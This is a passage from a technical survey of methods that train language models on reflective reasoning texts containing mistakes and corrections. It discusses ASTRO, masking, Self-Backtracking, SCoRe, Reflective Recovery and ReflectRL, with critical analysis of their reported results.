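and the search goes back to the bad one. It returns sooner to a wrong step that the teacher finds probable than to one that it finds unlikely. The trees should therefore be richest in mistakes that the teacher is inclined to make.

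Kim and colleagues ran 32 rounds per problem and allowed up to 50 steps in a path. This gives up to 4,096 completions per problem (32 × 8 × 16), and up to about 85 million across their 20,700 trees.

### From the tree to a text

To make the text, a program first picks one correct ending. To qualify, the ending must pass all eight of the teacher's checks of the whole path for lucky guesses and skipped work. About 14,000 of the trees had at least one ending that passed. The program then picks zero, one or two wrong endings at random, no two with the same answer.

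A small tree for the price problem might look like this:

```
0  The problem
└─ 1  Let the original price be P.
   ├─ 2  The two changes cancel, so P = 96.                      WRONG
   └─ 3  After both changes the price is 1.2 × 0.8P = 0.96P.
      ├─ 4  So P = 0.96 × 96 = 92.16.                            WRONG
      └─ 5  So P = 96 / 0.96 = 100.                              CORRECT
```

Suppose the program picks both wrong endings. It then has three paths to merge: 0–1–2, 0–1–3–4 and 0–1–3–5. It writes the first in full. The second shares steps 0 and 1 with the first, so the program returns to step 1, the last shared step, and adds 3 and 4. The third shares steps 0, 1 and 3 with the second, so the program returns to step 3 and adds 5. The merged route is 0, 1, 2, back to 1, 3, 4, back to 3, 5.

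The teacher then rewrites the route as continuous prose, one step at a time. At each return, the program inserts a fixed question and an expression of doubt, and the teacher adds a sentence that names the step to go back to. If the paths have only the problem in common, the sentence announces a restart. The finished text would read roughly as follows, with the fixed phrases in italics and shortened after the first:

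> Let the original price be P. The two changes cancel, so P = 96. *But wait, are we solving the problem correctly so far? Hmm... I'm not sure.* Let's go back to where we called the original price P. After both changes the price is 1.2 × 0.8P = 0.96P. *But wait... It seems correct so far.* So P = 0.96 × 96 = 92.16. *But wait... I'm not sure.* Let's go back to where we found that the final price is 0.96P. So P = 96 / 0.96 = 100. *But wait... It seems correct so far.*

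The same "But wait" question therefore comes before both approval and doubt. The program inserts it after intermediate steps from which most completions succeed, and again after the final answer. Kim and colleagues wanted the student to write the question before judging its work. If the question appeared only after mistakes, the student would have to judge a step wrong before writing the question.

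Unlike those in LEMMA or journey learning, the reflections never give a reason for the doubt. The program identifies 96 as wrong from the answer key, without explaining the error in the text. The wrong paths also continue all the way to a wrong answer, which seriously hurt results when Pan and colleagues tried it with LEMMA.

The merging rule also means that the student sees no examples of doubt in the middle of an attempt. The solver goes back only after reaching a wrong final answer, so whenever it stops to reflect before then, it approves the work so far.

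One of the fine-tuned student's solutions fits this pattern. The problem concerns a woman who walks to a coffee shop at different speeds. The solution contains an algebra mistake that gives a walking speed of 10.81 km/h instead of 2.5, followed by a check that wrongly concludes the work is on the right track. It expresses doubt only after reaching a final answer of 237.84 minutes, then returns to an early step and arrives at the correct answer, 204. It never mentions the algebra mistake. The problem comes from a competition whose answers are always whole numbers, so the decimal in 237.84 may have been enough to indicate an error.

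The training set contains about 36,000 texts. Kim and colleagues aimed for one direct solution and three reflective texts per problem, but many trees had too few distinct wrong answers, so about a third of the final set are direct solutions. The reflective texts contain 18,700 returns to an intermediate step and 8,200 restarts, slightly more than one return or restart per text.

### The same trees without the wrong turns

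Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the student, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for a single pass over the texts, which took 40 minutes on 64 processors. They then trained it with reinforcement learning for about ten days on 256 processors, using about 8,700 problems that the student solved between 1% and 75% of the time.

As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy of the student on the same number of examples for the same problems, using only direct solutions from the same trees, and then applied the same reinforcement learning. This avoids a weakness of the comparison between LEMMA and DART-Math, where different teachers wrote the two training sets.

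The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt. AMC and AIME are American school competitions, and AIME is the harder of the two. Their scores are averages over 16 attempts.

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solutions, after fine-tuning | 65.8 | 45.2 | 16.7 |
| Reflective texts, after fine-tuning | 69.6 | 51.9 | 13.3 or 16.3 |
| Direct solutions, after reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 60.5 | 27.1 |
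| Reflective texts, after reinforcement learning | 81.8 | 64.4 | 30.0 |

The reflective copy finished ahead on all three tests, and its average score was higher throughout reinforcement learning. But the leads are small. The 2-point lead on MATH-500 is ten problems, and the standard error of a score near 80 on that test is about 1.8 points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a lead of 2.9 points is less than one problem per attempt. When each copy gave the majority answer of eight attempts, the lead shrank to 1.0 point on AMC and 1.7 on AIME.

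Reinforcement learning helped far more than including the wrong turns did. It raised the direct copy's MATH-500 score by 14 points, to 4 points above the score of the teacher that built the trees.

After fine-tuning alone, the reflective copy scored higher than the other copy on MATH-500 and AMC but lower on AIME. The size of the AIME gap is unclear because Kim and colleagues report the reflective copy's score as 13.3 in the control experiment's table and 16.3 in the main results table. The other copy scored 16.7, so the two are nearly equal if 16.3 is right. The control table's scores of 13.3 and 16.7 correspond to exactly four and five correct answers out of 30, as they would if they came from one attempt rather than an average of 16. The AIME difference at this stage is probably too uncertain to interpret.

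The control also doesn't account for text length. A reflective text contains one or two wrong paths in addition to a correct one, so the reflective copy trained on more tokens. During reinforcement learning, its solutions to the training problems grew from about 1,700 tokens to 6,000, while those of the direct copy grew from 1,000 to 2,000. The reflective copy led by 2 to 4 points, but it wrote about three times as much per answer. The direct copy might have gained as much by using the same number of tokens for independent attempts.

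Kim and colleagues also cite a correlation as a strong sign that turning back helps the model solve hard problems. During reinforcement learning, the reflective copy turned back more often as its scores rose, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 on the three tests. But each data point is a saved version of the same model from the same training run, and anything that grows steadily during training will correlate with accuracy. Solution length correlated with accuracy just as strongly, at 0.83 to 0.86. Separating the effect of turning back from that of length would require comparing models that turn back at different rates but write the same amount.

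Reinforcement learning also changed how the student searched. The merging rule had kept the same wrong answer from appearing twice in a training text. But in one printed solution, the fully trained student got a sum of 242 instead of the correct 236, started over from the beginning, followed nearly the same steps and got 242 again.

The method also failed on the teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. When Kim and colleagues tried to train it in the same way, its solutions grew uncontrollably long during reinforcement learning and its scores collapsed.

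### Searching images and charts

*Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (Sarch, Saha and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to questions about images. In its system, ViGoRL, every reasoning step includes the coordinates of a point in the image. A 72-billion-parameter teacher model built search trees for 1,500 questions, which yielded about 30,000 training texts. Some were direct solutions, and the others contained a failed attempt, the fixed phrase "wait, that seems off", and then reasoning that reached the correct answer.

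The students, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, then went through reinforcement learning. On 300 spatial questions, the smaller one backtracked 0.47 times per question on average. The teacher never backtracked when simply asked to think step by step, and neither did a student trained by reinforcement learning alone. When Sarch and colleagues used the same tree search but left out the coordinates, the student backtracked only 0.02 times per question, so the trees alone were not sufficient. Perhaps backtracking requires something definite to return to, such as a particular spot in the picture.

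Their results are less clear on whether tree search beats simpler data. They trained another student on the teacher's successful solutions, which included coordinates but no search. This student scored 63.3 on new questions of the kind used in training, and the student trained on trees scored 62.9. On BLINK, a different set of visual questions, the student trained on trees scored 48.5 and the other scored 46.2, each with a margin of error of about 2.3 points. Tree search may help on unfamiliar questions, but this difference is too small to be sure.

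All these methods can produce a text in which the solver announces one correction and then makes a different one. *ViCo* (Duan, Jiao and colleagues, September 2026) dealt with this problem in models that look at a chart and write a program to draw it. After each try, the model sees the chart its program drew, lists what is wrong and what it plans to change, and writes a new version. Reflection is easier here than in mathematics because the model can see the result of its mistake.

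The student builds the tree from its own attempts, without a stronger teacher. A separate model compares each list of planned changes with the program that follows and scores, from 0 to 1, how faithfully the program carries them out. If the score is below 0.8, the step gets no reward, even when the new chart is better. The search also stops exploring a branch after repeated steps without improvement.

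An 8-billion-parameter student scored 73.3 on ChartMimic, a test of copying charts, before training and 81.5 after training with the full method. Without the consistency check, it scored 76.4 after training, so the check accounts for 5.1 of the 8.2 points gained. This is good evidence that reflections make better training data when the next step acts on them, at least where a program can measure each improvement. There would be little to check in ASTRO, because "I'm not sure" doesn't specify a change.

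Duan and colleagues also edit the best path before training on it. They delete every round of reflection and coding that failed to improve the chart and join the rest. Leaving the failed rounds in lowered the ChartMimic score to 77.8 and the share of programs that ran from 99.2% to 89.1%. However, the edited texts contain no examples of what to do when a correction doesn't work.

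## Which mistakes should the data contain, and does the model learn to repeat them?

Most of the methods described so far, including ASTRO, compute the training loss on the whole text, mistakes included. A student trained on thousands of mistaken sentences like "The two changes cancel" may therefore start to write them on problems it would otherwise have solved.

### Leaving the mistakes out of the loss

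Masking removes chosen tokens from the loss but leaves them in the text. For one training text, the full loss and the masked loss are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a token in a wrong step and 1 for any other token. The wrong step remains part of $y_{<t}$, so the model still reads it when it predicts the reflection and the correct path. It therefore trains on what to write after the mistake, but not on making the mistake.

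Suppose a text consists of an opening, the wrong step "The two changes cancel" and a correction, and the model gives these three parts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The full loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.3 − ln 0.1, or about 4.2. Raising the probability of the wrong step from 0.3 to 0.6 would lower this loss by 0.7, so training pushes that probability up. The masked loss omits the wrong step's term, so it is about 3.0 whatever probability the model gives that step.

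Step Rejection Fine-Tuning is a form of masking that keeps the failed runs of software agents but trains only on the steps that a critic judged correct. Masking requires a label for each step, which is not always available. ASTRO's trees, for instance, record only how often each step led to a correct answer.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that a student trained on a wrong step may learn to make the mistake, but that if the step is masked, the student may learn little more than it would from a clean solution.

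### An experiment with inserted mistakes

To test this, Ye and colleagues had to know for certain which steps were mistakes and which were corrections, so they used word problems generated by a program. Each problem lists how some quantities depend on others and asks for one of them. In one example, each dance studio has 17 daypacks and each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers, and the number of daypacks in each film studio is 12 more than the sum of the messenger backpacks in each film studio and the film studios at Central High. To keep the arithmetic easy, numbers start again from 0 after 22, so 17 + 13 = 7.

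The difficulty lies in the order of the steps. A typical mistake is to start on a quantity before its inputs are available. The program imitates this by inserting mistakes into correct solutions. Before each sentence, with probability *p*, it names a quantity that the solver cannot calculate yet, followed by a special marker that retracts it. It may then insert another with the same probability, so there are *p*/(1 − *p*) mistakes per sentence on average. That is one for every four sentences when *p* = 0.2 and one for every sentence when *p* = 0.5. In simplified wording, with "(go back)" in place of the marker, a training text might read:

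> Dance studio's daypacks: 17. Film studio's daypacks: *(go back)* Film studio's messenger backpacks: 13. Central High's film studios: 17 + 13 = 7. Film studio's daypacks: 12 + 13 + 7 = 9.

These mistakes are much shorter than the wrong paths in earlier sections. The solver names the quantity and immediately retracts it, without calculating anything or giving a reason.

Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch on texts with different values of *p*. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so those whose texts contained mistakes trained on fewer problems. This makes the comparison stricter than the one for ASTRO, where the reflective copy trained on more text. Many of the test problems were longer than any in training. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over all 30 tests, and the percentage on one of the hardest tests, whose problems have 23 operations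 each and state the question first.

| Value of *p* | All tests, full loss | All tests, masked | 23 operations, full loss | 23 operations, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mistakes) | 91.8 | – | 78.3 | – |
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 93.1 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 88.3 | 90.9 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 | 94.5 | 93.2 |

More mistakes gave better results. Masking made almost no difference to the averages, but it raised scores on some tests and lowered them on others. With *p* = 0.05, masking raised the score on the 23-operation problems by 3.5 points when the question came first and lowered it by 5.4 points when the question came last.

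The models seldom repeated the mistakes in their training data. With *p* = 0.2 and no masking, the model retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average, even on long problems, although a training solution of sixteen sentences contains about four retractions. With *p* = 0.5 it retracted between two and four, and masking reduced that number. Their correct solutions contained no more unnecessary steps than those of the model trained on data without mistakes.

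Ye and colleagues explain this by the fact that the mistakes are spread over many wrong choices. Suppose two quantities are ready to calculate and eight are not. Even if half the training texts choose a wrong quantity at this point, each correct choice has a probability of about 25% and each wrong one only about 6%. A model that picks the most probable continuation therefore picks a correct one.

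By the same reasoning, tempting mistakes are riskier than random ones. People who rush the price problem tend to make the same mistake. If half the training texts on such problems contain the mistaken claim that the changes cancel, while the other half begin correctly in several different ways, the mistake may well be the most probable continuation. Every text in a set like LEMMA contains a mistake. So masking could matter for realistic mistakes even though it hardly mattered for the random ones.

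### Detecting a mistake, and learning to correct it later

In Ye and colleagues' experiments, training on mistakes and their corrections raised accuracy more than detecting mistakes and trying again. They very lightly modified the model trained without mistakes so that it could predict, with 99% accuracy, whether a quantity it had just named was ready to calculate. They used these predictions to erase bad steps and sample new ones, up to ten times per solution. On the 23-operation problems with the question last, this raised accuracy only from about 78% to 80%. A perfect detector with up to 50 new tries reached 87%, while the model trained with *p* = 0.5 reached 94% without a detector.

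Developers who start from a finished model have to add this skill later. Ye and colleagues tried this with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of extra parameters and keeps the original ones fixed. They took a model trained on text without mistakes and fine-tuned it on plenty of text with mistakes, but its accuracy did not improve significantly. With *p* = 0.2, average accuracy over all tests ranged from 85.2% to 92.9%, depending on the number of extra parameters and on masking, compared with 91.8% before fine-tuning.

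In these experiments, masking raised the average at every size of LoRA, by 5.3 points at the smallest and about 1 point at the largest. A model with few adjustable parameters may pick up the mistakes more easily than the corrections, though this is only a guess. Training all the parameters brought the average to 96.9, with or without masking, but took as much new text as the original pretraining.

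Ye and colleagues therefore recommend putting corrections into the pretraining data rather than teaching them through fine-tuning. This is discouraging for methods like LEMMA but doesn't rule them out, because the model in the experiment had never seen a retraction before fine-tuning. A real pretrained model has probably seen some, even if writers usually delete their errors before publishing, as Ye and colleagues argue.

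Crude mistakes may be good enough if they are rare, but a training set with many mistakes needs real ones. In another version, the program took a quantity from later in the correct solution, inserted it early and retracted it, without checking whether the solver could already calculate it. With *p* = 0.1, the average was 95.5, slightly above the 94.9 for real mistakes. With *p* = 0.5, it fell to 74.6, far below the 91.8 from training without mistakes, presumably because the model had learned to retract good steps.

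### Training a model to signal a return

In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built masking into a method they call Self-Backtracking. They used Countdown, the number game described in the previous section. Half of their 500,000 training examples were direct solutions. Each of the others contained the start of a correct solution, followed by a wrong step and a marker that means "go back".

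Take the problem of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5. A correct solution starts with 2 + 3 = 5, which leaves 5 and 5. A training text could continue with the wrong step 5 − 5 = 0 and then the marker. For a direct solution *y*, an opening *o*, a wrong step *e* and the marker *b*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(b \mid x, o, e).$$

The first two terms train the model to write direct solutions and correct openings. The third trains it to write the marker after a wrong step. The loss has no term $-\log \pi_\theta(e \mid x, o)$, so it does not train the model to write the wrong step $e$.

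The text stops at the marker, so it doesn't include a replacement for the wrong step. When the model answers a new problem, a program samples several solutions and sets aside those that contain the marker. For some of these, it can also delete the last step and let the model continue from there. Finally, it picks the solution to which the model assigns the highest probability.

The table gives the percentage of new problems solved by two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters. In a single attempt, the model picks the most probable token at each step.

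| Training data and use | 1 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Direct solutions only, single attempt | 28.9 | 32.7 |
| With wrong steps and markers, single attempt | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| With wrong steps and markers, 32 samples, no going back | 72.1 | 58.1 |
| With wrong steps and markers, 32 samples, going back once | 73.8 | 62.0 |

Training on the markers didn't help on a single attempt. The large gains came from sampling many solutions and discarding those the model had marked as wrong. Repairing the marked solutions added only 1.6 points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger one. Yang and colleagues conclude that the marker works as a built-in judge of the solution so far. That is plausible, since the smaller model reached only 40.7 when a separate scoring model chose the best of eight solutions. But they don't report how a model trained only on direct solutions performs with the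 same sampling and selection, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the markers.

The wrong steps were also easy to recognise, since four-fifths were false calculations or used numbers the player did not have. The other fifth were legal moves that led away from the solution. The experiments varied the amount of search and the share of backtracking data but not the masking, so we can't tell from them whether masking the wrong step mattered.

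Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the correct solutions the search had found. After one round, the smaller model's accuracy on single attempts rose by about 40 points, almost to the level of the full search.

### A student's own mistakes go out of date

LEMMA lost nearly all its gain on MATH without the mistakes its teacher invented, which suggests that another model's mistakes can be useful. The argument for using the student's own mistakes is that those are the ones it will have to correct. However, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) showed that even the student's own mistakes can be the wrong ones to train on.

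They worked at Google DeepMind and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an early Gemini model. The model solved a MATH problem, was told that its solution might contain an error, and then wrote a second solution, rather than correcting itself within a single text. It received the same instruction whether or not the first solution was right.

One of their training sets paired the model's wrong solutions with correct solutions to the same problems, much as joined texts do. The table shows the results for this training set and for SCoRe, the method they proposed instead. The last two columns give the percentages of all problems on which the second attempt changed a wrong answer to a right one and a right answer to a wrong one.

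| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Before training, the model's second attempts were less accurate than its first, because it changed many correct answers to wrong ones. Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and correct solutions mainly taught it to keep its correct answers, and it corrected hardly any more of its wrong ones. When Kumar and colleagues added pairs in which both solutions were correct, the model never changed a wrong answer to a correct one or a correct answer to a wrong one on its second attempt.

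To find out why, they tested the model's corrections repeatedly during fine-tuning. The model corrected more and more of the mistakes in a fixed set of first attempts it had written before training, but it got worse at correcting first attempts it had just written. It had changed since making the mistakes it was trained on.

The results for programming are similar. Fine-tuning on pairs raised a Gemini model's success at repairing programs by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the fine-tuned model tried to improve its own programs, its second attempt scored 1.8 points below the first. Before fine-tuning, the second attempt had scored 3 points above the first. Tests that give a model somebody else's mistakes can therefore be misleading about whether it corrects its own. MathChat, on which LEMMA and RefAug did so well, is one of these tests.

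Reinforcement learning avoids outdated mistakes because the model trains on attempts it has just made. But Kumar and colleagues found that rewarding a correct second attempt was not enough, because the model learned to give its best answer the first time and then repeat it.

SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first trains the second attempt while holding the first attempt close to that of the original model, so that there are still mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus of

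$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

to the reward for the second, where *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Correcting a mistake therefore earns an extra α, spoiling a correct answer costs α, and repeating an answer earns nothing extra. The second attempt then improved on the first by 4.4 points. Without the first stage, the improvement was 2.2 points, and without the bonus it was 2.6. Even with SCoRe, the first attempt improved by more than that, from 52.6 to 60.0.

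### Recovering from the model's own failed attempts

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, combine fine-tuning on the student's own mistakes with masking. Their students are two models with 7 and 14 billion parameters that already write long reflective solutions, because their developers trained them on the output of DeepSeek's R1. The method has four steps:

1. The model makes eight attempts at each of 3,000 hard mathematics problems, and a program keeps the wrong ones.
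2. The program cuts each wrong attempt halfway through.
3. The model continues from the cut five times, and the program keeps the continuations that reach the correct answer.
4. The model trains on these continuations, with the first half of the text masked.

Nobody adds a reflection phrase or marks the mistake. For the price problem, the first half of a long failed attempt might include "The two changes cancel", and the student would train on whatever continuation led from there to 100. But the error could just as easily come in the second half. The first half would then contain no mistake to recover from, and the student would train on the end of an ordinary correct solution. Chen and colleagues say only that the first halves are likely to contain errors.

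When each method used 6,000 texts from the same model, Reflective Recovery scored 0.3 to 3.3 points higher than rejection sampling on all seven tests, for both trained models. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 30.0 before training, 34.7 after rejection sampling and 37.5 after Reflective Recovery. Training on ordinary correct solutions alone therefore achieved more than half of the gain on this test.

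Their more striking claim concerns larger training sets. The score from rejection sampling on AIME 2025 fell from 35.3 with 8,000 texts to 30.0 with 10,000, while Reflective Recovery reached 43.3. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to the lack of any examples of recovery. However, their set of 10,000 recovery texts also included a second round, in which the model tried again on attempts that it had failed to rescue in the first. The results for the 7-billion model with and without the second round are very different:

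| 10,000 training texts | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Science questions (GPQA) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 52.2 | 30.0 | 48.5 | 34.9 |
| Reflective Recovery, first round only | 52.9 | 33.3 | 51.7 | 35.0 |
| Reflective Recovery, both rounds | 60.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 36.1 |
| 4,000 from rejection sampling, 6,000 from Reflective Recovery | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.0 | 37.3 |

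With first-round texts alone, Reflective Recovery's scores also fell between 8,000 and 10,000 texts, from 56.7 to 52.9 on AIME 2024 and from 40.0 to 33.3 on AIME 2025. Examples of recovery therefore didn't prevent the decline, but adding the second round did, perhaps because it brought in harder problems. Chen and colleagues don't give rejection sampling a comparable second round with extra attempts at the problems it had missed. They also report no repeated training runs, and the AIME tests are small, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

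The choice of problems could also explain part of the smaller advantage. Recovery texts can come only from problems that the model failed at least once in eight attempts, whereas rejection sampling also collects solutions to problems that it always solves. Chen and colleagues match the number of texts but don't mention matching the problems. DART-Math gained 6.9 points on MATH just by favouring hard problems, so a difference in difficulty could easily account for leads of 0.3 to 3.3 points.

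Moving the cut might have helped separate these explanations. A cut three-quarters of the way through is more likely to come after an error, so it should give the model more practice at recovery. It raised the score on AIME 2024 from 56.7 to 60.0, but lowered scores or left them unchanged on the other six tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is often beyond repair so late in a failed attempt. But a later cut probably also leaves less text to train on, which could have the same effect on scores.

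### Repairing an expert's failed solutions

*ReflectRL* (Bi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses another model's mistakes, but only during training. The mistakes come from 69,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 that an automatic checker had marked as wrong. These solutions go into the prompt during reinforcement learning, with a warning that they may contain errors and an instruction to derive the correct answer. The mistakes are therefore never in the text that the student trains on, which has much the same effect as masking.

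The student makes eight attempts at each problem. For the first 50 training steps, four of the eight prompts include the failed solution. That number then falls gradually, to two at step 150 and none by step 250. The failed solutions are removed because the student won't have them when it is used, and the change is gradual because switching abruptly gave worse results.

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and the failed solutions can supply them. In GRPO, a common method that Bi and colleagues build on, each attempt *i* gets the score

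$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the eight attempts. Training makes attempts with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. Suppose that all eight attempts would fail without help, but four of them see the failed solution and two of those succeed. Then μ = 0.25 and σ = 0.43, so the two successes score +1.73 and the six failures −0.58. But training makes those successes more probable only in reply to a prompt that contains the failed solution. The benefit still has to carry over to prompts without one.

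DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and EchoRL is a rival addition that trains further on selected parts of successful attempts. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student, the average scores over six mathematics tests were as follows.

| Training | Alone | With EchoRL | With ReflectRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.0 | 38.5 | 42.4 |
| DAPO | 38.4 | 39.8 | 43.5 |

Fine-tuning on a similar number of R1's correct solutions gave 36.4. The gain over GRPO was 1.3 points for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.7 for one with 3 billion. By step 500, the 7-billion-parameter student's answers were around 420 tokens long, compared with more than 800 for GRPO alone, so training on repairs had evidently not taught it to write long corrections.

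The effect of a failed solution depended on its source. R1's failures raised the student's accuracy on hard problems, and the benefit grew during training. The student's own failures helped only a little. Failures by a weaker model lowered its accuracy, as did R1's failed solutions to other problems. According to an automatic scorer of reasoning steps, R1's failures stay correct for longer before going wrong. Bi and colleagues removed parts of these failures and found that both the correct opening and the part around the error contributed.

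This does not contradict Reflective Recovery, which uses only the student's own failures, because the two methods use failures differently. In Reflective Recovery, the student continues its own text, so it practises on the kind of mistake it makes, at least at the start of training. A stronger model's attempt also gives the student many good steps it could not have written itself. The advantage of R1's failures is therefore not evidence that R1's mistakes are better to learn from.

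Correct solutions by R1 helped at first, but the student moved rapidly away from its original behaviour and its accuracy collapsed. Bi and colleagues argue that the student can simply imitate a correct solution, whereas a flawed one forces it to reason.

Some of ReflectRL's gains may have little to do with reasoning. More than half of its improvement over GRPO on the six mathematics tests comes from Minerva, where the score rose from 19.1 to 37.5. The average gain on the other five is 2.9 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model trained with GRPO alone scored 22.5. Guessing would score about 25, so that model was probably failing to give its answers in the required form. Bi and colleagues nevertheless take the rise to 65.4 with ReflectRL as a sign of general reasoning ability. The score they report for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training, 13.4 on MATH-500,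 also seems low, since the same model scored 50.4 on MATH in the test of LEMMA described earlier.

The automatic checker may also have rejected some of R1's correct solutions. In the successful repair that Bi and colleagues print, the problem is to find the number that gives a quotient of 10 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 20. The only fault the student's reply identifies in the earlier solution is that it checked the result as 210 ÷ 20 = 10.5, which suggests that R1 had already found the correct answer, 210. If the failed solutions often contain the right answer, the student could get some of its rewards by copying it.

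## Do trained reflections correct wrong answers, or does the first answer get better?

Mostly the first answer gets better. In two versions of an experiment by Kang and colleagues, better first answers accounted for 93% and 70% of the gain from training on texts with more reflection. But the researchers counted only what follows a complete answer as reflection. If the model corrects a mistake during its first attempt, that correction counts towards the first answer, so the model may still have learned to correct itself before completing an answer.

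### Splitting a score at the first answer

A long chain of thought often contains several answers. On the price problem, a model might write that the original price was 96, rework the problem and get 100, then check by another method and get 100 again. Kang and colleagues call each of these a candidate answer, and the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. The reflection between 96 and 100 is corrective, and the one between 100 and 100 is confirmatory.

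The accuracy of the final answers then splits into

$$A_{\text{final}} = A_{\text{first}} + C - S,$$

where *C* is the share of solutions that go from a wrong first answer to a correct final one, and *S* is the share that go the other way. ASTRO's control experiment compared only final scores, so it cannot separate these parts.

The researchers found the candidate answers by giving each text to another language model, which listed every line that stated an answer but did not judge whether the answers were right. People checked 426 of them and accepted 94%.

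They applied the method to eight open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, using 3,427 solutions per model from five mathematics tests. Over 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. Reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points to the average score. (The average token counts they print imply a slightly lower range, 15% to 41%.)

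The 2% figure understates how useful reflection was, because most reflections follow an answer that is already correct, and models often restate an answer many times. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave nearly seven candidate answers per problem. Its score rose from 92.2 on first answers to 97.4 on final answers, a net removal of two-thirds of its errors. That gain takes only about 5 corrections per hundred solutions, which contain roughly 590 reflections.

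The effect also depends heavily on the test. The table averages the eight models' scores, and its last column divides the gain by the share of first answers that were wrong.

| Test | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Wrong first answers corrected, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 2% |
| AIME 2025 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 5% |
| AMC | 88.5 | 89.0 | 5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 69.2 | 75.1 | 19% |
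| MATH-500 | 90.9 | 94.7 | 42% |

Reflection after the first answer barely changed accuracy on AIME 2024 but removed about two-fifths of the errors on MATH-500. Some of this difference may come from how answers were extracted. AIME answers are whole numbers, which are easy to recognise. The other two tests near the bottom of the table also ask for expressions. If the extractor recorded only part of a correct first answer, the full answer would look like a correction when it appeared later.

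The models also reflected more on MATH-500, where they had less to correct, averaging 5.6 candidate answers per solution compared with 3.7 on AIME 2024.

To test what happens without the reflections, Kang and colleagues then trained a small model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. This used 29.9% fewer tokens and lowered the average score from 84.7 to 80.9. The 3.8-point loss is close to the 3.5 points attributed to this model's reflections in the split. They also used a second small model to predict from the problem alone whether a correction was likely. When it was, Qwen3-8B was allowed three candidate answers. With this addition, it used 24.5% fewer tokens and lost 2.9 points.

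*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports a worse result for QwQ, another open reasoning model. When QwQ checked its first answers, it corrected none of the wrong ones and changed three correct ones to incorrect ones.

### Training on more reflection, and on more corrections

For the first training experiment, Kang and colleagues collected correct solutions in which the correct answer appeared more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting each solution after its first candidate answer, after its second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written the solution then added a short final response to each cut version so that the text did not stop abruptly.

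Texts with a later cut are longer, so the researchers removed examples until each set had 28 million tokens. The set with the earliest cut covered 6,754 problems, and the one with the latest cut only 3,405. The student models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows how much better they did, on average, with the latest cut than with the earliest.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Total gain | From the first answer | From later reflection |
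|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.05 | 3.75 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.80 | 2.65 | 1.15 |

Training on half as many problems, with more reflection on each, therefore worked better. Cutting the Qwen3-8B texts at the latest point made the student models write 5,636 more tokens of reflection per solution, but the number of tokens before the first answer stayed about the same.

Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections show the student several ways to solve a problem. RefAug supports this because it also improved first answers by adding reasoning after a correct solution.

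However, this experiment could hardly have taught the students to correct wrong answers. Every text contained a correct solution even when it stopped at the first candidate answer, so that answer must have been correct. Nearly all the added reflections just confirmed it.

The second experiment varied the number of corrections. Qwen3-8B generated two solutions to each of about 6,000 problems, one with at least one corrective reflection and one in which every candidate answer was correct. The researchers built five training sets from these problems, using the corrective solution for 0% to 100% of the problems in each set. In the table, "correction rate" is the probability that the next candidate answer after a wrong one is correct.

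| Share of corrective texts | Llama accuracy | Llama correction rate | Qwen accuracy | Qwen correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9 | 5.0% | 44.1 | 4.1% |
| 25% | 26.2 | 5.9% | 44.8 | 4.6% |
| 50% | 27.3 | 5.8% | 43.1 | 4.5% |
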